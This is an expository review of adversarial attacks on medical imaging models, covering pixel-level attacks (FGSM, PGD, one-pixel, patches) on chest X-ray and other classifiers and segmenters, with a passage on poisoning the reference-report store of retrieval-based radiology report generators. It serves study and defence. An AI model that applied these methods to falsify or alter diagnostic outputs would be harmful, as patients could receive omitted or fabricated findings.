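# Adversarial attacks on medical image analysis, and defences for systems that write radiology reports

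## What an adversarial attack is and how a machine writes a radiology report

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong output. In medical imaging, the input is a scan, such as a chest X-ray or a CT slice. The output may be a diagnosis label, an outline around a tumour or, in newer systems, the whole text of a radiology report. Researchers have attacked labelling and outlining models many times, but report-writing models much less often.

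A radiologist writes a radiology report after reading a scan. Its findings section describes what looks normal and abnormal, and it usually also has an impression, which picks out the most important observations. Models that write such reports (report generators) attract interest largely because radiologists are scarce. *Automated radiology report generation* (Huang, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites the Royal College of Radiologists, which found that the United Kingdom was 30% short of clinical radiologists in 2023 and expected the shortfall to reach 40% by 2028. If a hospital adopts a generator to save reading time, fewer people will check the text against the scan, so it matters how easily someone could make that text wrong.

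### The formal definition

Write x for the image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, y for the right answer and θ for the model's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a single number for how wrong the model is: close to zero when the model gives y a high probability, large when it doesn't. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the image, adding a change δ that has to stay within a budget ε:

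maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set the problem up this way in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the defender then looking for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In the older version, from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial examples", fixed the wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest δ that would produce it. A number in this literature may therefore measure either the damage done within a fixed budget or the budget needed for a fixed amount of damage, and a reader can't compare the two directly.

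The bars around δ stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Two changes can have similar L2 norms but very different L-infinity norms. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), shifting every pixel by 2/255, or two steps on the 8-bit scale, gives an L2 norm of about 1.76 and an L-infinity norm of about 0.008. Turning three black pixels white gives almost the same L2 norm, 1.73, but an L-infinity norm of 1. Most people would not notice the first change but might well spot the three white dots.

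To find a good δ, an attacker normally uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient has one number per pixel, which is how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. Training requires the same kind of calculation for the weights, so software that can train a network can usually compute the gradient for its input too. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along this gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones.

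Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for why such tiny changes work, starting with a simple model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each pixel by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, the sum moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. The effect therefore grows with the size of the image, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. In the 224 by 224 example, the sum shifts by about 393 times m, as much as if 393 typical pixels had flipped from black to white. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. With ε at 0.007, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to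 a photograph.

Random noise is much weaker than an adversarial change of the same size, because its effects on the model's output mostly cancel out. When Szegedy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits barely readable. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. A hospital that tests its model on grainy or badly exposed scans therefore learns very little about how the model would withstand a deliberate attack.

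The definition assumes that a small change under the chosen norm does not change the true answer, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. This is easier to accept for a photo of a panda than for an X-ray, where a faint shadow over a small area can be the finding. Carlini and colleagues also call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but they defend its use because a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Some medical attacks do not limit the change to a small norm. *CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) changes the clinical concepts in a case and generates a new chest X-ray to match, so there is no small δ to measure.

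### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

A claim that a model "is vulnerable" means little without a threat model, the list of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the two standard goals of an attack on a classifier C. An untargeted attack needs any wrong label, C(x + δ) ≠ y, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label that the attacker picked, C(x + δ) = y*. Neither definition transfers neatly to a report, because a report has no single label and two radiologists will word the same findings differently. The useful clinical equivalents are omission, where the text leaves out a finding that is present, and fabrication, where it states one that is absent. An insurance fraudster would presumably want a fabrication and somebody trying to hide a disease would want an omission, but neither would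 benefit from an attack that only makes the prose clumsy.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and at best can send it images and read its outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks can still work, and recent query-based ones on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the taxonomy.

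An attacker can also build the image on their own model and then use it on someone else's, which is called a transfer attack. Szegedy and colleagues found early on that this works, but not equally well on every model. In their digit experiments, examples made to fool one model completely gave other models error rates from 2% to 87%. An attack that works on a public model might therefore work on a private one, but someone has to test it there to know.

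Research on image attacks usually assumes that the attacker can edit the pixels directly. In a hospital, the attacker would need write access to the image file somewhere between the scanner and the model, and getting that access would itself be a conventional security breach.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. The attack defined above targets a finished model in use, and security researchers call it evasion. In poisoning, the attacker slips false examples into the training data. A backdoor combines the two, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds it to an image to trigger the error. Some newer systems look up similar past reports before they write, which allows an attack that fits neither category well. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) targets that store of reports, leaving the patient's scan and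 the model's weights unchanged. In one of its examples, the attacker changes a reference report with no acute cardiopulmonary process into one with a "mild" process and mild enlargement of the heart.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of embodied AI systems, notes that success rates in its field can't be compared directly across threat models or objectives. The same is true in medical imaging. A 90% success rate for a white-box attack that counts any wrong label as a success may be less worrying than a 20% rate for a transfer attack that removes a chosen tumour from the report.

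### How a report generator works

Most report generators have an encoder, which turns the image into numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into words. *Semantically Informed Salient Regions Guided Radiology Report Generation* (2025) traces this design to machine translation. In report generation, the scan takes the place of the sentence to be translated.

R2Gen, introduced in *Generating Radiology Reports via Memory-driven Transformer* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2020), is a good example to walk through because many later systems are partly based on it or are compared with it.

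1. A convolutional network with 101 layers (ResNet101), pre-trained on everyday photographs, goes over the X-ray and produces a list of 2,048 numbers for each patch of the image.
2. A Transformer encoder relates the patches to one another, so that what the model holds about the left lung base can depend on what it found on the right.
3. A Transformer decoder looks at the encoded patches and at the words written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next.
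4. The system adds a token and repeats the step until the report ends. R2Gen keeps the three most promising partial reports going at once, a technique called beam search.

R2Gen added a small memory that carries stock patterns from one step to the next, because phrases such as "the lungs are clear bilaterally" recur often in radiology reports.

The probability of a whole report Y = y₁, …, y_T is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the image and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and training minimises

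L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, image)

where the sum runs over every token of the radiologist's report. An attacker can use the same formula with the weights fixed and the pixels free: raise L for the true report, or write a false report and lower L for that. But the formula gives every token equal standing. Suppose a report has 60 tokens, and one of them is the "no" in "no pneumothorax". An attack could raise the total loss a good deal by nudging the model from "unremarkable" to "within normal limits" a dozen times over, and harm nobody. Or it could flip the one "no" and hardly move the total. With a classifier, a higher loss on the right label leads fairly directly to a wrong answer. With a report generator somebody has to read the text, or score it in some way, to know what the attack did.

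Each new token also depends on the ones before it. In training, those earlier tokens come from the radiologist's report, but in use they come from the model itself, so one changed word early in a sentence can change the words that follow. For example, once the decoder has written "small left", "pleural effusion" becomes a likely continuation.

Decoders have changed a lot since 2020. Early generators used recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time and tend to lose earlier information over long passages. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (2024) found that every encoder-decoder system among the 2023 and 2024 papers it reviewed had a Transformer decoder, and that eight of the works it covered used R2Gen's decoder unchanged. More recently, researchers have replaced these small decoders with general large language models. *RadJEPA*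 (2026) has the usual arrangement of an image encoder with frozen weights, a two-layer network (the projector) that converts image features into a form the language model can take in, and Vicuna-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, as the decoder. Vicuna alone is over eighty times the size of R2Gen, which has 83.5 million parameters according to *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (2026).

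An attacker who has the model can still compute the gradient from the words back through the bigger decoder, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. Freezing the encoder only stops training from changing its weights. If several products shared one public encoder, an attacker could in principle design an attack on that encoder alone and hope it worked on the products. Vision-language models accept typed instructions as well as a scan, which gives an attacker a second input to manipulate. *When Background Matters* (2026) shows a subtle failure in such models, in which the answer still names the right kind of scan but the key clinical descriptors have changed.

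### MIMIC-CXR and the scoring of reports

Much of this research depends on one dataset, MIMIC-CXR, which holds 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,835 studies (a study is one visit's set of images) at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with the radiologists' reports. Those figures come from *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a public leaderboard for report generators, which also points out that papers split the data inconsistently. *ReXrank* scores models on 2,347 test studies, while *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) uses only frontal images and only studies whose report has a findings section. The test set that Chen and colleagues used has 5,159 images, but they come from only 293 patients at one hospital.

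Researchers score a generated report by comparing it with the one the radiologist wrote. The older scores count shared words. BLEU measures what share of the generated text's short word sequences also occur in the reference. BLEU-2 uses sequences of up to two words, and BLEU-4 up to four. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Both scores came from work on general text, and neither gives more weight to the words that matter to a patient.

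In a made-up example, a radiologist writes "the heart is normal in size and there is no pleural effusion". Generator A produces the same sentence with "a" in place of "no". Nine of its eleven pairs of adjacent words match the radiologist's, but it reports fluid around the lung that isn't there. Generator B produces "heart size is normal without pleural effusion", which is correct, but only two of its six pairs match. An attack study that reported only a drop in BLEU could miss the first error and count the second sentence as damage from the attack.

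Clinical scores try to fix this by extracting the medical content from both texts and comparing it. One common method uses an automatic labeller, CheXpert or its successor CheXbert, to mark 14 categories, such as pneumothorax or support devices, in each text and then checks whether the labels agree. RadGraph-F1 measures the overlap in clinical entities and the relations between them. RadCliQ combines several of these scores with BLEU. GREEN uses a language model to find and explain clinically significant errors, which is closer to what a radiologist would do but makes the result depend on another model.

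The two families really can come apart. On the CheXpert Plus dataset, *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* gives these figures for two generators:

| Generator | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 0.081 | 0.246 | 0.181 |
| M2KT | 0.078 | 0.247 | 0.058 |

F1 combines precision (the share of stated findings that are right) with recall (the share of real findings that the text mentions). These two models score practically the same on shared words, but one does three times better than the other on clinical content.

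A generator's accuracy on clean images sets the baseline for any attack. On MIMIC-CXR, Chen and colleagues measured a recall of 0.273 for R2Gen, so even without an attack, its reports included only a little over a quarter of the labels found in the radiologists' reports. Progress since then looks modest on these measures. *RadJEPA* reached an F1 of 0.326 across the 14 labels and a BLEU-4 of 0.101, against R2Gen's 0.103, although the test cuts and averaging may differ. Because generators this unreliable often omit findings, an experiment that counts omissions after an attack has to subtract the ones the model would have made anyway. Conversely, a generator that relies on stock sentences might look resistant to attack simply because it makes little use of the image.

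### Three meanings of "adversarial"

The word covers three different things in this literature, and a search for "adversarial" and "radiology report" will return all of them mixed together.

The word "adversarial" is used in three ways. It can describe the attack already defined. It can also refer to adversarial training, a defence in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model to give the correct answers for them. Goodfellow and colleagues used this defence on a network that classifies handwritten digits and cut its error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The third use is in generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. The "adversary" in a GAN is part of the training method, and most GAN papers don't involve an attack.

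The wording overlaps partly for historical reasons, since Ian Goodfellow was first author of both the 2014 paper that introduced GANs and the paper that introduced FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues also describe adversarial training as learning to play "an adversarial game". One experiment can involve two of the senses. An attacker can use a conditional GAN, whose output image follows an input such as a label or a mask, to add a tumour to a scan or remove one, which is an attack in the first sense made with a tool named after the third. But a paper that trains a report generator against a discriminator to get more natural prose does not address security, even if its title includes the word "adversarial".

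### What each kind of evidence can show

When researchers find a δ that makes a model miss a pneumothorax in the laboratory, they prove that the model can fail in this way. How often anyone outside a lab could carry out such an attack depends on the threat model. Failed attacks prove much less, since someone may later find a better one.

Researchers need reader studies to find out whether a person would notice an alteration, because they can't determine this from a norm. These studies show radiologists altered scans and record what they diagnose or whether they suspect tampering. The results apply only to those readers under those conditions. For example, a radiologist who knows that some of the images are fake looks at them differently from one on a normal shift.

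When a developer adds a defence and the standard attacks fail, it is easy to read too much into the result. Carlini and colleagues think such evidence is of very limited use, because the standard attacks were developed against older defences. A meaningful test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Past results support this view. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that circumvented 13 published defences and another that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. Testing on many ordinary images isn't enough either, because it can miss rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

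*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) notes that existing reviews report vulnerability across radiological classification, segmentation and report generation, and that most tests on chest X-rays use attacks on the pixels themselves. Reviews cover only what researchers have studied, so a review's claim that report generators are vulnerable may rest on a handful of experiments, or on classifier results that the reviewer applied to report generators.

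Incident records are the only direct evidence of what real attackers do, which is often crude. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples the system had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of gradient-based optimisation. A lack of recorded incidents is harder to interpret, particularly in radiology. Report generators already make so many ordinary mistakes that a hospital would have good reason to assume a false sentence was another one.

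## Small pixel changes tested on image classifiers and segmentation models

It is easy to tell whether an attack on a classifier has worked, because a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumothorax" (air in the space around the lung) and "no finding" is either right or wrong. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tabulated nearly 60 attack studies from 2018 to 2024. Most attacked classifiers, 14 included segmentation models (which outline an organ or lesion), and none attacked a report generator. The methods still matter for report generators because an attacker can compute the gradients of those models too.

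### From one gradient step to many

FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The method is quick because it needs only one gradient calculation. But the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting image. In a deep network, the best direction may change a short distance away, so a single long step can miss it.

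The basic iterative method (BIM) takes T shorter steps of size α, and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ₋₁, y))

PGD adds a random start and a correction, written Π, which keeps the image inside the budget:

xₜ = Π(xₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ₋₁, y)))

In practice the attacker does the following:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
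3. Find any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, and put it back at the edge of the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually a few dozen times.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) changes the quantity that the attacker optimises. A confident classifier can give the right answer a probability so close to 1 that the loss barely responds to small changes in the image. Carlini and Wagner worked instead with the logits, the raw scores that a network produces before it turns them into probabilities. If z_y is the logit of the right answer, the attacker lowers

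f = max(z_y − (highest logit among the wrong answers), −κ)

Suppose a network scores pneumothorax, the correct label, at 9 and "no finding" at 4. The correct label leads by 5, and the attack succeeds once that lead drops below zero. The constant κ sets how far below zero the attacker tries to push it. In one version, the attacker also tries to keep the L2 size of the change small. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) used the L-infinity version, which lowers f with the same small steps and corrections as PGD.

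### A worked example

The linear model from Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation can estimate the probability of disease if its total is converted into a probability. In a hypothetical example, again with greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels, the average size of a weight is 0.01 and one X-ray scores +2, which is a probability of 0.88.

With ε at 2/255, an attacker can lower the score by 50,176 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 3.9. The score ends at about −1.9, a probability of 0.13, so the classifier classifies the patient as healthy. A budget just above 1/255 would have lowered the score to zero.

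If all the weights were exactly 0.01 in size and each pixel moved up or down by 2/255 at random, the score would typically shift by only about 0.02. This classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so FGSM finds the worst possible change in one step. PGD's extra steps help only when the model is nonlinear, as deep networks are.

### The first medical tests

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) attacked three classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. The classifiers detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, pneumothorax in chest X-rays and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The team had fine-tuned each one from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on everyday photographs. They ran 20 steps of PGD with ε at 0.02, which is about five grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the black-box test, they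 created the adversarial images using a separately trained model, then used them against the original classifiers.

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment a year later on the same three tasks, also with a ResNet-50, and looked for the smallest perturbation budget that would work. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in both experiments.

| Images | Finlayson and colleagues: clean | PGD, ε = 0.02 | PGD, transferred | Ma and colleagues: clean | FGSM, ε = 1/255 | PGD, ε = 1/255 |
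|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% | 91.0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% | 94.0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% | 87.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

These classifiers had essentially no resistance to an attacker who had their weights. They also gave wrong answers with high confidence. The chest X-ray model's average confidence rose from 96% on clean images to 100% on attacked ones, so a hospital couldn't have used low confidence as a warning. When Ma and colleagues lowered the limit on pixel changes to 0.3/255, less than a third of one grey level, PGD still cut accuracy on chest X-rays to 0.56%. An ordinary 8-bit image file can't store a change that small because it records only whole grey levels, but many medical formats store finer ones.

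The transfer results are impressive, but the test favoured the attack because the second model had the same architecture as the first and learned the same task. A real attacker might not know the target model's architecture or task. Finlayson and colleagues judged for themselves that the changes were invisible and didn't run a reader study.

The chest X-ray classifier that Ma and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 94% on clean images, but its AUC was only 0.61. AUC measures how well a model ranks diseased images above healthy ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model can have high accuracy and a poor AUC when nearly all the images are healthy and it labels nearly every image healthy. Finlayson and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they pasted an ordinary image patch onto the X-rays as a control. The AUC fell to 0.54 while accuracy stayed at 92%. So, at least in Ma and colleagues'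 later experiment, the fall in accuracy from 94% to zero partly reflects a classifier that hadn't learned much about pneumothorax.

### One change for every image

FGSM and PGD produce a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker can add to any image of the same kind. To find it, the attacker raises the average loss over a large set of images:

maximise the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) over many images x, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

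A universal attack, which applies the same pixel changes to every image, takes longer to prepare, but the attacker then needs no calculation for a new patient's scan. Dong and colleagues describe universal attacks on classifiers of skin photographs, X-rays and retinal scans, and one on a model that segments MRI scans. In one of these studies, Hirano and colleagues found that untargeted universal changes transferred to other models better than targeted ones.

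Finlayson and colleagues also tested adversarial patches. They optimised a small picture to push the classifier towards a chosen answer, on average, across many images, positions and rotations. The patch reduced accuracy to below 1% on all three tasks when they had access to the model, and to below 10% when they made the patch using a different model. Control patches, cut from the images that the model had classified most confidently, left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%, so covering part of the image doesn't explain the effect. Anyone looking at the scan would see the patch, but an attacker could in principle stick one on a camera lens without changing the image file.

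### Changing a single pixel

A one-pixel attack limits how many pixels change instead of how much each one changes. It would fail on the linear classifier above, because turning one typical pixel from black to white shifts the score by only 0.01. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023) tried the attack on deep networks, mostly ResNet-50, with images of 224 by 224 pixels.

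A greyscale image of that size allows about 12.8 million one-pixel changes, too many to try one by one. They searched with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of guesses and doesn't need a gradient:

1. Generate 100 random candidates, each with a position and a grey level.
2. Make 100 new candidates. For each, take one existing candidate at random and add half the difference between two others.
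3. Pair each new candidate with an old one, run both altered images through the classifier, and keep whichever is closer to the goal.
4. Stop when the attack succeeds, or after 100 rounds.

That is roughly 10,000 runs of the model at most, and it took them about three minutes per image on average. The attacker needs to see the model's probabilities but not its weights. These are the success rates for one pixel on three sets of greyscale images:

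| Images | Healthy to diseased | Diseased to healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia or normal | 64% | 0% |
| Cross-sectional retinal scans, three diseases or normal | 62% | 0%, 0% and 3% |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19, pneumonia or normal | 21% | 1.5% for COVID-19, 4% for pneumonia |

The attack could often make a healthy image be classified as diseased, but hardly ever the reverse, and using three pixels made little difference. For pneumonia, this was because the model already had a strong bias towards that diagnosis. On clean test images, it caught every case of pneumonia but recognised only 65% of the healthy images, so it was easier to change its answer from healthy to pneumonia than from pneumonia to healthy.

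On a larger chest X-ray set with 14 possible diseases, success rates were 85% to 95%. Here Tsai and colleagues counted any change in the list of diseases as a success, even if the model kept the original finding and only added another. Still, the model classified 156 of the 400 diseased images they attacked as normal. The apparent contradiction with the table comes from the different setup. They trained this model without any healthy images, and "normal" meant that no disease scored above 50%, so one pixel only had to push a borderline score below that threshold.

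### Attacks on segmentation masks

A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as "tumour" or "background". The attacker can use the same gradient methods with a loss that sums the errors over all the pixels. The usual measure of damage is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct outlines share divided by the area that either covers.

Dong and colleagues credit Ozbulak and colleagues with the first attack designed for medical segmentation, the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack of 2019. In this targeted attack, the attacker chooses a false outline in advance and alters the image until the model produces it. Ozbulak and colleagues tested it on images of skin lesions and of the optic disc, the spot in the retina that doctors examine for glaucoma. A smooth, plausible outline in the wrong place is more worrying than a ragged one because it gives a doctor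 no reason to check it.

Later attacks needed less access to the model. Cui and colleagues (2021) used differential evolution to attack segmentation models as black boxes. According to Dong and colleagues, this attack had to change only 1% of the pixels, or about 500 in a 224 by 224 image. Researchers have also attacked steps before diagnosis. One group found that a slight rotation during an MRI scan could spoil the image that a network reconstructs from raw scanner data, and another altered the settings that turn ultrasound signals into a picture.

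IoU can be a misleading measure of harm. Suppose a scan contains one tumour of 950 pixels and another of 50. If an attack makes the model miss the small tumour completely, the IoU is 0.95. If the attack makes the model miss a thin rim around both tumours, 100 pixels in all, the IoU is 0.90. The second attack lowers IoU more, but it would matter much less to most patients than an undetected tumour.

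### Attacks designed for medical images

The attacks described so far came from research on everyday photographs. Some researchers have tried to exploit features specific to scans, but their results are harder to judge, partly because the comparisons with older attacks are often uneven.

The Stabilized Medical Image Attack (Qi and colleagues, 2021) adds a loss term that keeps the variance of the perturbation low, so that the search doesn't get stuck on noise that suits a single image. The main loss term, as Dong and colleagues describe it, pushes the model's output away from the right answer. Qi and colleagues applied the attack to classification and segmentation of CT, endoscopy and retinal images.

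*Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) shows that a security measure can make image classifiers less accurate. Hospitals can embed an invisible code, or watermark, in a scan to prove where it came from. The researchers embedded codes of 100 to 1,000 bits in X-rays, brain MRI scans and lung CT scans, and tested three classifiers. Accuracy on the CT scans fell by about 50% with the strongest watermarks. On the MRI scans, the two larger networks lost only 5%, and that took a fairly strong watermark. For each watermark strength and length, the researchers tried 81 combinations of position settings and reported the most damaging one. A hospital would presumably put its watermark in a fixed place, so the typical effect would be smaller than these figures.

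Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, attacked images by removing information rather than adding it. They described each image with numbers called moments, whose low orders capture broad shapes and high orders capture fine detail, then discarded the high orders and rebuilt the image. With moments up to order 40, one network's accuracy on chest X-rays fell to 54%. Its accuracy was 84% under FGSM at an ε of 0.07, even though FGSM distorted the images more on a standard measure of visual similarity. On images of cell nuclei, the moment method lowered a segmentation model's IoU by nearly 20%, compared with 3.5% for the other attacks.

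This comparison favours the new method, because the FGSM and PGD images were built on an unrelated dataset to make them count as black-box attacks. It's also debatable whether the new method is an attack, since nothing is optimised against the model and the result is closer to heavy compression. Keeping moments up to order 40 reduced each 299 by 299 pixel X-ray in that experiment from 89,401 numbers to 1,681. The experiment suggests that a hospital could cause similar errors by accident if it sent badly compressed scans to a classifier.

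The newest of these methods is from November 2025. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, limit the change to the lesion itself. One network finds the lesion and a second one, the generator, produces the perturbation. They train the generator to lower

L = −L_adv − λ₁ · L_CAM + λ₂ · L_LBP

L_adv is the ordinary classification loss on the altered image. L_CAM measures how far the attack has shifted the classifier's heat map, which shows the regions that contributed most to its answer. L_LBP measures damage to the texture by comparing each pixel with its eight neighbours before and after the attack. The generator learns to raise the first two and keep the third low. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are 1 and 0.5. Once trained, the generator can alter a new image in one pass. The main aim is to make the attack transfer better to other networks.

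Li and colleagues tested LatAtk on skin photographs with seven diagnoses, retinal photographs with five grades of disease, and two-class versions of both. On the seven skin diagnoses, it fooled the target in 43% to 86% of cases and did better than all six older attacks in every pairing. Its advantage mostly disappeared on the other sets. In 27 of the 64 pairings in their tables, at least one older attack had a higher success rate. In one pairing on the retinal images, for example, the older Stabilized Medical Image Attack had a success rate of 95%, compared with 78% for LatAtk.

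There are other reasons to be careful with these numbers. The paper gives ε as 0.01 in one place (about 3 grey levels) and 0.1 in another (about 26), and Apostolidis and Papakostas could already see small changes in MRI scans at 0.07. The success rate also includes images that the target had misclassified before the attack, and the four targets misclassified 9% to 18% of clean images. Li and colleagues report the same 57.81% success rate against ResNet-50 for VMI-FGSM, one of the older attacks, whichever of three networks they built it on. Identical rates would be very unlikely for a transfer attack and may well be a mistake. All four target networks date from before 2018, so we can learn little about current models even from this recent work.

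### Are medical models unusually fragile?

Ma and colleagues gave weak evidence for their conclusion that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones, though later papers often repeat it as established fact. They found that pixel changes of 1/255 were enough for attacks on scans, and cited earlier work in which attacks on photographs needed more than 8/255. But the attacks on photographs had to produce a particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted as a success on the scans. In Goodfellow and colleagues' GoogLeNet example, which used a photograph and accepted any wrong label, an ε of only 0.007 (about 1.8/255) was enough.

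Researchers have since made a fairer comparison, with the same network (VGG16) and the same attacks for every dataset. Three of the datasets were for cancer imaging. The other two were MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This is what PGD did with a perturbation size of 0.004, about one grey level:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
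| Brain MRI | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 25.6% |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 23.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 71.9% |
| MNIST | 99.1% | 99.0% |

The medical models clearly did worse. Most attacks succeeded on the scans with a perturbation below 0.004, but needed more than 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and more than 0.07 on MNIST. These thresholds are rough, but the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 is larger than the gap between CIFAR-10 and the scans, so the difference may not be due to the images being medical. Resolution is an obvious possible explanation, since the effect of many tiny changes grows with the number of pixels. A scan that goes into the network at 224 by 224 has 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit, which has only 784.

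Ma and colleagues favour model size as the explanation. They argue that networks designed for a thousand kinds of photograph are too complex for a simple medical task, and that this makes the loss rise very steeply around each image. When they plotted the loss around a few images, it was much steeper for scans than for photographs. However, they didn't test the idea directly by training smaller networks on the same scans. Other results count against this explanation. VGG16 is surely far too large for handwritten digits, yet MNIST, a dataset of such digits, was the hardest to attack. MobileNetV2, a small network, was the most vulnerable of the three that Apostolidis and Papakostas tested, and they suggested that its small size was the reason. Dong and colleagues also report that attacks in an early study succeeded less often against deeper networks. These results don't refute the explanation,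 because the attacks differed, but they make it less convincing.

Ma and colleagues' other explanation is image texture. Scans contain a lot of fine biological texture, and they found that the regions that most affected the output were larger in some scans than in photographs. They accept that this is only a partial explanation, because many photographs also have complex textures. The moment experiments fit a more general version of the idea, in which classifiers rely on fine detail that people barely notice but that predicts the right answer in training. That would apply to photographs as much as to scans.

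A third possibility is that medical models inherit their weakness from pretraining on natural images. Finlayson, Ma, Li and their colleagues all started from networks trained on everyday photographs, and Finlayson and colleagues warned that such a narrow choice of networks could help attacks transfer. Pretraining can't explain the gap between scans and MNIST, because the VGG16 networks were pretrained for every dataset, but it might explain why attacks transfer so easily between medical models.

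There is good evidence that many medical classifiers fail when an attacker changes each pixel by about one grey level, but it is much less certain that they fail because they are medical. Testing this would require training small and large networks, with and without pretraining, on scans and photographs of the same resolution with the same number of classes.

### Problems with the chest X-ray studies

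Chest X-rays matter most for report generation, and several features of these experiments make their results hard to apply to a hospital.

Many patients have more than one disease. In the chest X-ray data that Tsai and colleagues tabulated, 40% of the diseased images had at least two labels. Ma and colleagues used only images with a single label, and Finlayson and colleagues compared pneumothorax with "no finding". These choices make a successful attack easy to define, but they exclude the harder cases. If an attack removes the label "effusion" but leaves "pneumonia", the patient still gets a doctor's attention. If it adds "infiltration" to an X-ray that already shows pneumonia, it may do no harm.

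The correct answer is also often uncertain. Tsai and colleagues showed some of their images to a chest doctor, who thought that an X-ray labelled "infiltration" was normal and that the shadow was probably muscle. When a label is wrong, an attack that changes the model's answer may correct it, but the study will still count the attack as a success. Finlayson and colleagues point out that specialists disagree even on well-defined tasks, and that an attacker could deliberately choose borderline images, where nobody could prove afterwards that the answer was wrong.

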